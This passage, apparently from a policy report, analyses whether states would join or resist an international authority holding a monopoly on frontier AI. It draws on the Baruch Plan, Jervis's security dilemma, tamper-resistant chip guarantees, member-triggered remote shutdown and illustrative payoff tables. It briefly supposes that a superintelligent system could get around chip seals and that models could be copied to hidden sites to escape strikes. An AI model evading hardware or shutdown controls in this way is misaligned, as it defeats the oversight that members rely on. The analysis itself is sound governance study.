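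An error of 0.02 in governments' estimates would be enough to mislead them. If they estimate 0.07, the true value might be 0.09, where seven states are enough, or 0.05, where all ten together would have only an even chance, less than the 0.6 they need. Governments that overestimated the lead would submit when resistance was worth the risk, and those that underestimated it would resist when the risk was too great.

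Kreps proposes indicators that outsiders could follow without seeing a developer's secrets, such as published test results, the amount of computing power in use, and the energy that data centres consume. These would reveal a large new training run, but would be less likely to reveal a better method that got more from the same chips, which could also change the lead.

The authority would also be a biased source of information. It would have reason to understate its progress while other states could still stop it, and to advertise its lead once they could not, so that nobody tried. Outsiders would know this and might not believe the authority in either case. Members with staff in the laboratories would know more, so the best-informed governments would be those that had already joined.

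### Whether the lead would be decisive

A government could measure the AI gap accurately and still not know how much power that gap gave the authority. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which more than half the participants thought technological progress had at least an even chance of becoming over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. If progress were ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's rate. A state that far behind might find its defences obsolete.

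But if Mazarr is right that inventions will still take years to become products or weapons, a six-month lead in research could shrink to very little by the time the technology is in use. Spies might also copy the authority's advances soon after it made them. In the longer term, Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to let others build superintelligence on widely available hardware. To keep a monopoly based on control of chips, the authority would then need either much more intrusive inspections or a continually growing lead.

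Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to doubt that any lead would end all resistance. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear opponent in a first strike, or build a perfect defence against retaliation. The opponent could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons. The attacker could never rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. On this view, even a state with an immense advantage in wealth and conventional weapons could not safely invade a nuclear-armed country.

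If Fearon is right, a large enough lead would make resistance pointless for Uruguay or Kenya, but perhaps no lead would do so for Russia or India. But the authority would only need to prevent frontier training. It might do this without an invasion, by sabotaging data centres or cutting off chips, and a threat of nuclear retaliation for either would be hard to believe. A nuclear power could probably protect its territory and government from the authority and still lose its AI programme.

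The same reluctance would restrain the authority. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from an activity that looked harmless. Partly for this reason, they criticise Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 proposal that the United States use a healthy lead to oversee an international safety regime. Aschenbrenner seemed to assume that China would not attack while the United States was building superintelligence, and that Washington could afterwards intimidate or disarm Beijing without unacceptable losses. An authority without China as a member would be making the same two assumptions.

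Fearon's argument is about nuclear attack and defence, but a superintelligent system might find other ways to win. Fearon also warns that AGI could help people carry out mass subversion that weakens a society from within. If the authority used its systems this way, it could break a government's will to resist without attacking its missiles. Rendall and colleagues doubt that people can forecast such a contest at all, and compare the attempt to gorillas speculating about how humans might defeat them.

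The uncertainty would not necessarily make governments cautious. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, regardless of what it can do. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might do so again if it saw a rival gaining a decisive advantage. A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent within a year could therefore attack the authority at once, even if Fearon is right and the deterrent would have survived.

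## Whether its intentions and weapons would look dangerous

A nuclear power that attacked in those circumstances would be acting on what it believed the authority meant to do with its lead. In Walt's theory, the level of threat depends on perceived intentions and offensive capability as well as power, so two bodies with equally good AI could provoke very different reactions. Governments judge a state's intentions partly from its record, which a new organisation would not have.

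### Judging the intentions of a shared body

Governments would have to look instead at who controlled the authority. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would need five other founders to agree before it could settle a major question. Japan might see that as a real limit, but China might expect the United States to get those votes whenever it wanted, since most of the other founders depend on American military protection.

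Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, is slightly more hopeful, suggesting that a project without China might still reassure Beijing if America's allies seemed likely to moderate American behaviour. Beijing would have much better evidence of this once the allies had voted down something Washington badly wanted.

The nationalities of the staff could matter as much as the division of votes. If most of the engineers and managers came from one country, its government might learn of a new capability months before other governments did. A mixed staff would make a plan for domination harder to hide, because engineers from several countries would have to keep the secret. Those engineers might also pass the authority's legitimate secrets to their home governments, but some members would probably accept leaks in exchange for early warning of such a plan.

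One powerful state could also capture the authority without changing any of its rules. It might pay most of the budget and threaten to stop, place loyal people in the few posts that control access to the models, or seize the data centres on its soil. A government planning this could readily sign a charter that declared peaceful aims, because the charter would not hinder it. Accepting a rule that let its rivals shut down those data centres would be better evidence of its intentions, because that rule could ruin such a plan.

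### Whether a strong power can bind itself

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry built a theory around this kind of restraint. A state that emerges from a major war far stronger than everyone else can dominate the others, abandon them, or try to build an order that will outlast its advantage. Ikenberry argues that a far-sighted victor has good reason to build the order. It accepts rules and joint institutions that limit how it can use its power, and in return weaker states accept its leadership. The weaker states gain some influence over its decisions, while the leader has less need to coerce them and keeps a favourable order after its lead has shrunk.

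Ikenberry's main example is the United States after 1945, which tied itself to Western Europe through NATO and to a wider group of countries through new economic institutions. He thinks democracies can make such commitments more convincingly because allies can follow their debates and lobby their officials. Realist critics reply that fear of the Soviet Union held the alliance together. NATO outlived the Soviet Union, which counts in Ikenberry's favour. But the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's authorisation, so institutions did not restrain it when it cared enough about the outcome.

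The authority might lack a leading state's main motive for restraint. In Ikenberry's account, such a state limits itself partly because it expects its lead to fade. An authority whose AI helped to build better AI might expect its lead to grow and to need its members less. Founders who wanted lasting limits would have to make them hard to remove early on, while members could still enforce them.

### The Baruch Plan

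In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up if an international authority took control of atomic energy everywhere. The proposal began with a committee led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, and consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer worked out the details. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the consultants assumed that inspections alone could not keep atomic energy under control. Their report of March 1946 therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. It would spread the plants among several countries, so that no state would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed.

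President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present a plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the proposed authority but left mining and refining to private companies. In his speech on 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he asked that the new body alone have the right to do research on atomic explosives, which is close to the authority considered here. He said it "must itself be the world's leader in the field of atomic knowledge", since otherwise it might fail to recognise misuse.

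Baruch's most conspicuous addition was a set of penalties, which states would agree on in advance, for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the new body's plants, or running a dangerous project without a licence. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a penalty. Baruch wanted to abolish the veto in these cases because there might be no time for debate. A government that seized a plant might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

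Under the plan, the United States would keep its bombs until late in the process. One of the first steps would be a survey of the world's uranium and thorium, including Soviet deposits about which the Americans knew little. Once the system of control was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and hand over its remaining knowledge. Carnegie Endowment (2005) gives a stricter version of this condition, in which the new body first had to be able to ensure that no other state could build a bomb. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, thought the plan unfair because the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were its secret research and its secret uranium, and it would have to reveal both before Washington decided whether to continue.

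On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty's entry into force. Each country would punish violators under its own laws. One UN committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would monitor compliance, both under a Security Council that kept its veto. The United States would have had to disarm before anyone could check whether others were building bombs, and it refused.

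The Soviet Union rejected Baruch's terms outright on 24 July. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), written from the Soviet side, stresses that the new body would have decided by majority vote, with the United States able to count on the majority. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called the plan a device for preserving the American monopoly.

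The Soviet position on inspection shifted. The historian David Holloway describes the change in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, using documents from Stalin's archive. On 12 October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned Molotov that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. The inspection bodies would have operated within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

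The commission voted on 30 December, with ten in favour, none against, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a New York Herald Tribune report reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The commission could only report to the Security Council, where a Soviet veto would have stopped the plan, and the Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

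The ten votes in favour are weak evidence that states would join a strong authority. Britain and France both voted for the plan, then tested their own bombs in 1952 and 1960. Governments that expected Moscow to block the plan could support it publicly with little risk of being bound by it.

### Which objection weighed most

The veto received the most attention but probably mattered least. It would not have protected a great power that broke the treaty, because the others could have responded outside the Security Council by any means they chose, including war. Abolishing the veto also would not have made a war against the Soviet Union any less terrible. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann made versions of this criticism at the time. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was crucial, which left little room for compromise.

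The American majority was a more practical concern because a hostile majority could have used routine decisions about inspections and licences against the Soviet Union without voting to punish it.

The order of disarmament was harder to resolve. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the United States would have given up little in the early stages and could have abandoned the process after learning Soviet secrets. They call this a "hidden U.S. veto". An American draft of December 1945 had allowed one stage to begin before the previous one was complete. But because only one side had bombs, any schedule would still have left somebody exposed for a time.

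Stalin's wish for a bomb lay behind these objections. He had begun a crash programme to build one in August 1945, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the Soviet bomb, and said Stalin knew Truman would not give up the American one. Gromyko was recalling this in old age, and historians know less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, but his account fits the archival evidence. Many American officials wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe, and they expected to stay ahead for years.

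Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes would have been enough to defeat the plan. The order of disarmament seems to have been the most serious objection to its terms, because it followed from the imbalance the plan was supposed to end. Even with better terms, the plan would have had to win over two governments that preferred to have the bomb. Likewise, a fairer voting rule might do little to attract a state determined to have its own frontier AI.

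The order of steps could cause even more trouble with AI than with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can watch a government dismantle a bomb, but a country that hands its model weights to the authority can secretly keep a copy. A country that revealed where its data centres are could not take that information back if the agreement collapsed. Chips would be easier because rival states could surrender them in equal batches, and neither would have to give up more than one batch before the other matched it.

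### Whether others can tell defence from attack

Soviet leaders had reason to fear Baruch's proposed body even if its founders were sincere. Robert Jervis explained how such fears arise in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A state that arms itself only for protection often makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm too, and everyone may end up worse off. The danger depends on whether attack has the advantage, meaning that it is easier to destroy or seize what another state has than to protect one's own. It also depends on whether the means of defence look different from the means of attack.

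| | Others can tell defence from attack | Others cannot tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence has the advantage** | Safest case: peaceful states can protect themselves and show that they are peaceful | States may misread one another, but can protect themselves without much threat to others |
| **Attack has the advantage** | Peaceful states may still need offensive weapons, but a build-up gives warning | Most dangerous case: states fear one another and gain by striking first |

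A peaceful state can sometimes reassure its neighbours by buying only defensive weapons. France did so in the 1930s, when it built fortifications along its border with Germany, but these gave it no way to help its allies in Eastern Europe. The authority would have a similar problem, because defences that only protected its own laboratories could not stop programmes in other countries.

### From inspection to armed force

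Inspections destroy nothing, so the authority would gain no military advantage just by inspecting first. But inspection can be hard to tell apart from spying. American press reports in 1999 revealed that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. An inspector who learned how a country used its AI could also learn where its army was weak.

Cutting off chip supplies would be slower and more visible. A country could stockpile chips beforehand, and its installed chips would keep working for years, so it would have time to negotiate. But slow pressure can still provoke a war. The United States cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, before its reserves ran down. A government whose AI industry was running short of chips might also decide to act while it still could.

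Remote shutdown would take away that time. If chips needed regular permission from the authority to run, the authority could disable a country's data centres within minutes, and the country could do little except replace the chips. How threatening this looked would depend on which chips it covered. Shutting down only large training clusters would mainly stop frontier AI. If the system covered every advanced chip, a shutdown might also disable hospitals, banks and air defences, and no government could be sure that the authority would use it only against forbidden training.

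Cyber attacks might frighten members most, because attackers usually need to break into a network well before they disrupt it. The authority would have to break into computers in countries that had done nothing wrong, in case they did something wrong later. The same access might let it cut off their electricity. Mueller points out that limited attacks of this kind can also remain secret, so members might suspect the authority whenever a power station failed, and it would struggle to prove its innocence.

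Armed force does more damage, but others can see some of its limits. A small force of missiles could destroy a remote data centre but could not occupy the country around it. Observers could count the missiles, check their locations and estimate their range. A large arsenal of stealthy missiles would look more dangerous. Nuclear powers would also worry that missiles built for data centres might hit their nuclear forces, so the authority could not reassure them just by keeping its arsenal small.

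The more destructive capability is therefore not always the more alarming one. A member might worry less about a few visible missiles than about a secret ability to enter all its networks.

### One system for defence and attack

Jervis's second variable is especially hard to assess for AI, because the same skill can be used to protect a computer network or attack one. A system that finds flaws in a bank's software can help the bank repair them or help a thief exploit them. An outsider who inspected the model would see the same abilities in either case, because the difference lies in what its operator does with the results.

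Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control, for two reasons. Its civilian and military uses look almost identical, so inspectors would need close access to tell them apart. AI is also spread throughout the economy and the armed forces, so close access would expose many other secrets. Nuclear technology shares the first problem, but it is used much less widely, so an inspector at a power plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. This helps explain why governments accept nuclear inspections.

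They expect AI to make military and civilian technology even harder to tell apart, including weapons that are now easy to recognise. A warship's shape depends partly on the cabins and life-support equipment its crew needs, but a cargo ship that steered itself could carry missiles and still look like a cargo ship. Converting civilian technology to military use could also be very fast, because retraining a model for a military task might take hours, while rebuilding a factory takes months.

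Governments can sometimes choose to restore the distinction between military and civilian technology. American and Soviet space rockets resembled long-range missiles in the 1960s. By the 1970s, both countries had moved their missiles to hardened underground silos at remote sites to protect them from attack. They continued to launch space rockets from above ground, so observers could tell the two apart. Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI distinguishable through similar measures, such as separate hardware, isolated networks and technical markers that civilian systems lack. They want leading states and companies to enforce these standards together, in what they call an "AI cartel", because they doubt that any single actor could control a technology so widely spread.

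A monopoly would make violations easier to recognize, as Baruch saw. If only one body could lawfully do dangerous work, visible work by anyone else would be "an unambiguous danger signal". With AI, all large training runs outside the authority's own laboratories would be illegal, so its inspectors would only have to find them, not decide whether they were civilian or military. Finding them would become harder as dangerous runs needed fewer chips.

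But the monopoly would not make the authority's own work easier to interpret. Its researchers would need to study cyber attacks to defend against them, and members could not tell from the model alone whether the researchers were also preparing to launch attacks. The authority could keep its enforcement tools on a separate network and let members' staff record each use, which would reveal ordinary misuse. These safeguards would reassure members less if the general system outside that network could learn the same skills in an afternoon.

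### Limits built into the chips

One response is to build the limits into AI chips, where the authority could not easily remove them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes chips with an extra processor sealed inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could prove what the chip had done or block a forbidden computation, so no government would need to show its rivals the model or the data.

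Such chips could support two kinds of guarantee. A balance-of-power guarantee would keep any state from getting far ahead in AI. To provide it, states might cap the size of training runs, share their leading models, or give one another a veto over new runs. A sovereignty guarantee would let a state get ahead but prevent it from using its lead to threaten others, for instance by developing a way to destroy their nuclear deterrents.

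A leading state would normally prefer to offer a sovereignty guarantee, because it would give up less. States that were behind would have reason to insist on balance while they still had bargaining power. A ban on missile defences is fairly easy to write, but nobody can list the weapons that AI may make possible in ten years. By the time an unforeseen weapon appeared, the states that were behind might have no leverage left to demand a new rule.

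The authority could help preserve the balance of power among its members, because none of them would own the leading AI systems. But it could not offer them a balance of power with itself, so they would have to rely on a guarantee that it would respect their sovereignty. Of the authority's promises, this is the one that chip-based verification is least able to check. For example, proving that no one was developing a new way to attack submarines might require monitoring most of the authority's research.

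States would also have to trust the chips. If two hostile blocs could not agree on a design, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the chip would lock whenever their outputs differed. Inspectors would then test a random sample of finished chips. If they tested one in a thousand, their chance of testing at least one of *n* doctored chips would be 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 63% for 1,000 doctored chips and over 99% for 5,000. A secret frontier programme that needed thousands of doctored chips would run a large risk of having at least one tested. But stealing a finished model might take only one doctored chip, which the sample would almost certainly miss.

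States could also divide control over the rules. In one arrangement, every update to the chips would need the signatures of all the major states or blocs involved, and would expire after about three months. If the members could not agree on new rules, a majority could extend the old ones. No government could quietly rewrite the rules in its own favour. This is a stronger form of the restraint that Ikenberry describes, because the limits would not depend entirely on the leader's goodwill.

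The requirement for unanimity would let a single state block repairs. If that state found a flaw that let it escape the rules on a very large number of chips, it could refuse to sign the repair and become the only state free to train what it liked. Partly for this reason, *International Security Applications* concludes that an agreement under which chips only report violations would probably be more stable than one under which they enforce the rules. If one side left a reporting agreement, the others could respond at once, because their own chips would not be locked.

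Chips with built-in limits would at least give members some warning. To escape these limits, an authority would have to break the chips' seals or manufacture unrestricted chips, and building a new supply takes years. A superintelligent system might get around the seals much sooner, so members would be unwise to treat the hardware as a permanent safeguard.

### Letting members halt the work

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS) would give member states their own means of stopping the central authority. It builds on the MAGIC proposal and on Hendrycks and colleagues' theory that states will threaten to sabotage dangerous projects. The authority would gather most of the world's frontier computing power in a few monitored facilities. If a member broke the rules, the authority could restrict that member's access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing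 power in general.

About 30% of the members, voting together, could use remote switches to turn off the organisation's computing facilities without its permission. The threshold might be higher, but it is meant to be low enough that no majority could protect a dangerous project. Individual states with strong enough armed forces could also attack a facility as a last resort. The organisation would place its facilities far from cities so that such an attack would kill few people.

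Setting the threshold for a shutdown means trading off missed dangers against false alarms. Suppose 20 members vote independently. If the authority's work is dangerous, each member has a 50% chance of recognising this and voting to stop it. If the work is safe, each has a 10% chance of voting to stop it anyway.

| Votes needed | Chance of stopping dangerous work | Chance of stopping safe work |
|---|---|---|
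| 1 | Over 99.9% | 88% |
| 6 (30%) | 98% | 1% |
| 10 (50%) | 59% | Under 0.001% |
| 15 (75%) | 2% | Almost zero |

A threshold of 30% works very well in this example, far better than a three-quarters majority. But governments do not vote independently. If six members always followed the same patron, they would stop safe work at least 10% of the time, and the patron could demand concessions for not using the switches. The members might also all mistake the same dangerous work for safe work, and then no threshold would help much.

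Attacks by individual states would be a less equal safeguard. France could threaten a remote data centre with missiles, but Kenya could not and would have to depend on the vote or on a stronger ally. Mueller doubts deliberate vulnerability more generally, because it reassures rivals only if they believe they could do enough damage to deter misconduct, and because it conflicts with the need to protect the same facilities from other attackers. An authority that could copy its models to a hidden site would also have much less to fear from a strike on its known sites.

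The shutdown switches would have both defensive and offensive uses, in Jervis's terms. A switch that turned off the authority's own data centres would protect the members. If the same system reached chips on members' territory, 30% of the members could use it against any one of the others. To reassure small states, the designers might have to make shutdown easy at the central facilities and much harder everywhere else.

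### Whether weaker powers would invite cheating

An authority with weaker means of coercion could frighten its members less, but states that wanted to cheat would also have less to fear. Suppose a government gains 10 if its secret AI programme succeeds and loses 5 if the authority stops it. If the authority's chance of stopping it is *q*, the government's expected gain from cheating is 10(1 − *q*) − 5*q*, which is positive when *q* is below two thirds.

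Suppose honest members gain 4 from belonging, but someone may capture the authority and turn its powers on them. The harm would depend on how strong those powers are.

| Powers | Chance of stopping a cheat | Harm to a member if someone misuses them | Expected harm with a 10% risk of misuse | Expected harm with a 30% risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection and supply cuts | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
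| Also remote shutdown | 0.8 | 20 | 2 | 6 |
| Also cyber attack and armed force | 0.95 | 60 | 6 | 18 |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a 10% risk of misuse gives the middle set of powers an expected harm of 2. Members gain 4, so they will accept those powers, which are strong enough to deter cheating. If the risk is 30%, members will accept only inspection and supply cuts, which are too weak to deter cheating. Safeguards against capture may therefore matter more than cutting the authority's powers, because a safeguard that reduces the risk from 30% to 10% allows members to accept an authority that can deter cheating.

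Heavier penalties could also make up for weaker powers. If a government lost 15 when the authority caught it, a 0.4 chance of being caught would be enough to deter cheating, and inspection combined with supply cuts would be sufficient. The penalty might be a long exclusion from trade in chips. This would work only if the other members were willing to bear their share of the cost. Baruch's insistence that punishment be certain reflected the same worry.

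The authority might also be able to tolerate some cheating. If it were years ahead, it could ignore a small secret programme for a while and try persuasion first, but with a lead of three months it might have to act at once on poor evidence. A larger lead would therefore let it keep milder means of coercion. Members would still have to trust it to keep using them with restraint, and the lead would make it harder for them to respond if it stopped doing so.

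## Whether shared benefits would buy membership

If the founders wanted the authority to rely less on coercion, they could offer other governments AI systems, computing power, money or training in return for giving up their own frontier programmes. Scholars of alliances disagree about how much such offers achieve. Schweller's theory implies that they could draw in many states, but Walt's study of superpower aid in the Middle East gives reason to doubt this.

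### Walt's test of foreign aid

Walt hypothesized that states choose allies to get material help, such as loans and weapons. The Middle East was a good place to test this because both superpowers gave a great deal of aid there, and a government that disliked one offer could ask for another. In a passage that Schweller quotes, Walt concluded that aid by itself had "relatively little impact on alliance choices".

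Large amounts of aid and close alliances often go together. Walt argued in 1985 that fear of the same enemy can cause both. It gives the richer country a reason to arm the poorer one, so the aid may be a result of the alliance.

Soviet aid won little loyalty from Egypt. The Soviet Union rebuilt the Egyptian army after Israel defeated it in 1967, and sent thousands of advisers. President Anwar Sadat expelled most of them in 1972 and had moved Egypt to the American side by the end of the decade. Withdrawing aid could also backfire. In July 1956 the United States cancelled an offer to help pay for the Aswan High Dam. Gamal Abdel Nasser, then Egypt's president, nationalised the Suez Canal a week later, and the Soviet Union eventually helped to finance the dam.

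Jack Levy and Michael Barnett, two critics whom Schweller discusses, think resources matter more than Walt's test suggests. They argue that Third World leaders form alliances to get money and arms they urgently need, partly to strengthen their own position at home. Sadat's change of sides fits their argument too, since Egypt's economy was in trouble and he hoped for Western money. Walt's test is also weak evidence about what aid can do for a government that feels safe, because he surveyed only threatened states.

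### How AI access differs from aid

Access to the authority's AI could be worth far more than most Cold War aid. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that AI agents turn capital into labour, a country with access could in effect enlarge its skilled workforce. Countries without reliable electricity or fast networks would gain much less, at least at first.

The authority would also have no direct competitor. Walt expected donors to have more influence when nobody else could supply the same thing. Nasser could replace American money with Soviet money, but a member that lost access to the authority's best model would be unable to get an equally good one elsewhere.

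A country that lost access to the authority's model could still use older models that anyone can download. Suppose the authority's model is worth 10 a year to a country and the best free model is worth 8. The country would lose only 2 a year without access. If ten years later the authority's model is still worth 10 but the best free model is worth only 3, it would lose 7. The authority's influence would therefore grow with its lead over free models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that users of open models can keep more of the profit they make with them, but that most developers outside the large laboratories lack the computing power and money to compete at the frontier. Older models would reduce the loss from losing access, but they would not help a country catch up.

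AI access is also unusually easy to withdraw. A donor that stopped sending tanks left the recipient with the tanks it already had, whereas the authority could close an account in an afternoon. This would help the authority enforce its rules but make its offer less attractive. Suppose access is worth 2 a year, and each year there is a chance *h* that the authority cuts it off for good. On average, access lasts 1/*h* years and is worth 2/*h* in total. At a 5% risk it is worth 40, but at a 20% risk it is worth only 10. A government offered a choice between this access and a single delivery of chips worth 15 should take the access at a 5% risk and the chips at a 20% risk.

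The governments that trusted the authority least would ask for benefits it could not take back, and those benefits would also be the most useful to a state that planned to leave.

### What the authority could share

| Benefit | How fast the authority could withdraw it | What a state would keep after leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Use of its models over the internet | Within minutes | Whatever it had made with them |
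| Computing time in its data centres | Within minutes | The results, including any narrow systems it had trained |
| Chips installed in the member's territory | Slowly, unless they had a remote lock | The chips, for several years |
| Copies of the models | Probably never | A model that gradually fell behind |
| Income | At the next payment | Its savings and whatever it had built |
| Training | Never | Its engineers, if they stayed |
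| A share in decisions | When the state left | Only what its officials had learned |

Trained engineers, chips or a copied model alone would not give a country frontier AI. A country with engineers but no chips would have to wait for hardware, and one with a copied model but no engineers could use it but not improve it much. The danger to the authority would come from a state that acquired all three.

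Belfield describes two ways to share a model that several countries have trained together. Users could reach it directly through an online interface, or the project could transfer it to a licensed organisation in each participating country, which could adapt the model to local needs and sell access to it. Running the model in several countries would also make it more efficient and quicker to respond. But Belfield wants the project's computers to be secure enough to keep out a hostile state's spies, and every transfer would create another site to guard. A government that left the project could also order its licensed organisation to keep the model running.

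An interface alone might do little for countries with few programmers. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to countries that private firms serve badly. The Collaborative would work with local businesses and governments to identify their needs. More speculatively, the paper suggests that such a body could make falling behind in the AI race less dangerous, because a country that lost would still have legitimate access to powerful AI. This reassurance would matter most to governments with no hope of winning the race.

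Income would leave members freer to choose, since governments could spend it on schools or anything else. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) lists several ways to move it across borders, including royalties, internationally governed funds, and formulas that divide a company's profits among countries. It argues that countries other than the one where an AI company has its headquarters also have a fair claim to the profits, because AI depends on their workers, data, energy and natural resources. Money would give members little independence in AI as long as the authority controlled the supply of chips. If chips became easy to buy or to do without, members could use the payments to finance a rival programme.

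The kind of training would matter too. A doctor who learned to use a diagnostic system would help a country benefit from the authority's AI, while an engineer who learned to train large models could help it build a competitor. The authority could freely offer courses in using AI and keep courses in building it for its own staff, but those staff would come from member countries and might take their skills home.

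Giving members a say in decisions would make the other benefits more reliable. If two thirds of the other members had to vote to cut a member off, a government could expect to keep its access for longer, and *h* in the calculation above would fall. The same rule would make it harder for the authority to punish a member that cheated, especially one with many allies.

Some of these offers would be payments for something the authority needed. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that many treaties work as deals, such as the Nagoya Protocol, under which those who profit from a country's plants, animals or microbes share the proceeds with that country. The Netherlands could ask for a lot in return for its chip-making machines. Malawi would mainly be offering a promise not to host forbidden training, which is worth little until someone wants to train a model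 there. The paper also argues that everyone bears some of the risk from AI and so deserves some of the benefit. This argument covers Malawi but gives it no way to make the authority share.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) likewise presents shared technology mainly as an incentive for states not at the forefront. It also cites *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), in which Dennis and colleagues suggest that leading states might welcome sharing because it could increase their share of the world market. This motive would be weaker under the authority, because the authority would gain the new customers instead of American or Chinese companies. The leading states would need other reasons to join, such as a large share of the votes or the fear of an accident.

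The same work describes a proposal that relies on exclusion. It resembles Belfield's certification scheme, but certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If the United States and China both took part, other states would have a strong reason to follow. A government that already depends on American AI would probably see this offer as a threat, because staying out would mean losing a benefit it already has, rather than being refused a new one.

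### When a rival gains more

A state may refuse a deal that would make it richer because a rival would gain more from it. Joseph Grieco, who also described binding, argues that states fear this because today's partner could use its gains against them later. In a 1988 article Grieco expressed a state's view of a deal as

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

where *V* is what the state gains, *W* is what its partner gains, and *k* is how much it minds the difference. Old allies would have a low *k* and enemies a high one.

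Suppose the authority's benefits would be worth 4 to India and 9 to China, which could make more use of them because it has more data centres and engineers. India's choice then depends on whether its refusal would stop the authority from forming.

| *k* | India joins | India refuses and the authority never forms | India refuses and China joins anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | −4.5 |
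| 1 | −1 | 0 | −9 |

If *k* is 1, India would prefer to have no authority. But if India cannot prevent one, joining is much better than staying out while China collects the benefits. Grieco's objection is therefore strongest for the few states that could stop the authority by refusing to join, above all the United States and China. Most other states cannot stop it, so the fear of a rival's gains gives them a reason to join.

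The founders could also change the shares. With *k* = 1, India would accept any deal that gave it at least half as much as China, so raising its benefit from 4 to 4.5 would be enough. The founders might do this by allocating computing time by population. But China would have its own *k* and might object to subsidising a competitor.

In 1991 the political scientists Duncan Snidal and Robert Powell each narrowed Grieco's argument. Snidal showed that relative gains matter less when many states take part, because a country that falls behind one partner may pull ahead of others. Powell argued that they matter mainly when a state can use its gains to threaten force. If Snidal is right, a large authority would be easier to form than a treaty between two rivals. Powell's argument is less encouraging, because a country might turn an advantage in AI into a military one much faster than an advantage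 in textiles.

Equal access would not produce equal gains. Two members could use the same model and still grow further apart because one had better laboratories for testing the model's ideas. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that governments may also treat scientific discoveries made by AI as strategic assets and keep them secret. It cites Canada's public spending on computing power, which supports national research and helps keep the resulting patents and profits in the country. Countries that hide their results also repeat one another's failed experiments.

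### The nuclear bargain

Governments have been trading nuclear technology for restraint since the 1950s. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency for peaceful use. The proposal led to the IAEA, but the agency's pool of uranium stayed small. The United States meanwhile supplied research reactors and training directly to many countries, which promised to use them peacefully.

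The Non-Proliferation Treaty turned this practice into a general bargain. Its members without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept inspections. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to support the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information.

Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the promised access to civilian nuclear technology can explain only some of this. Only about 30 countries run nuclear power stations. Most of the others gave up a weapon they had no realistic way to build, and many of them wanted their neighbours to give it up too. Countries could also sometimes get the technology without joining. In the 1970s Canada and West Germany sold power reactors to Argentina, and West Germany sold them to Brazil, although neither buyer had joined. The main suppliers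 did not agree until 1992 to make inspection of all a customer's nuclear facilities a general condition of sale.

South Korea is a better example of a state joining in return for benefits. It had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 but was exploring nuclear weapons in the early 1970s. Canada made ratification a condition of selling it a reactor, and South Korea ratified in April 1975. Under American pressure, it then gave up a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. South Korea also relied on American troops for its defence, so it had more at stake than reactors. A state that depends on a supplier for protection as well as technology is easier to persuade than one that wants only the technology.

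Sharing technology can also help a state develop nuclear weapons, as it did in India. Canada agreed in 1956 to give India a research reactor, and the United States supplied its heavy water. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but the agreements did not provide for effective inspections. Indian engineers separated plutonium from the reactor's fuel and used it in a 1974 nuclear test, which the government called a peaceful explosion. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the case is better evidence about sharing technology under weak rules than about Article IV itself.

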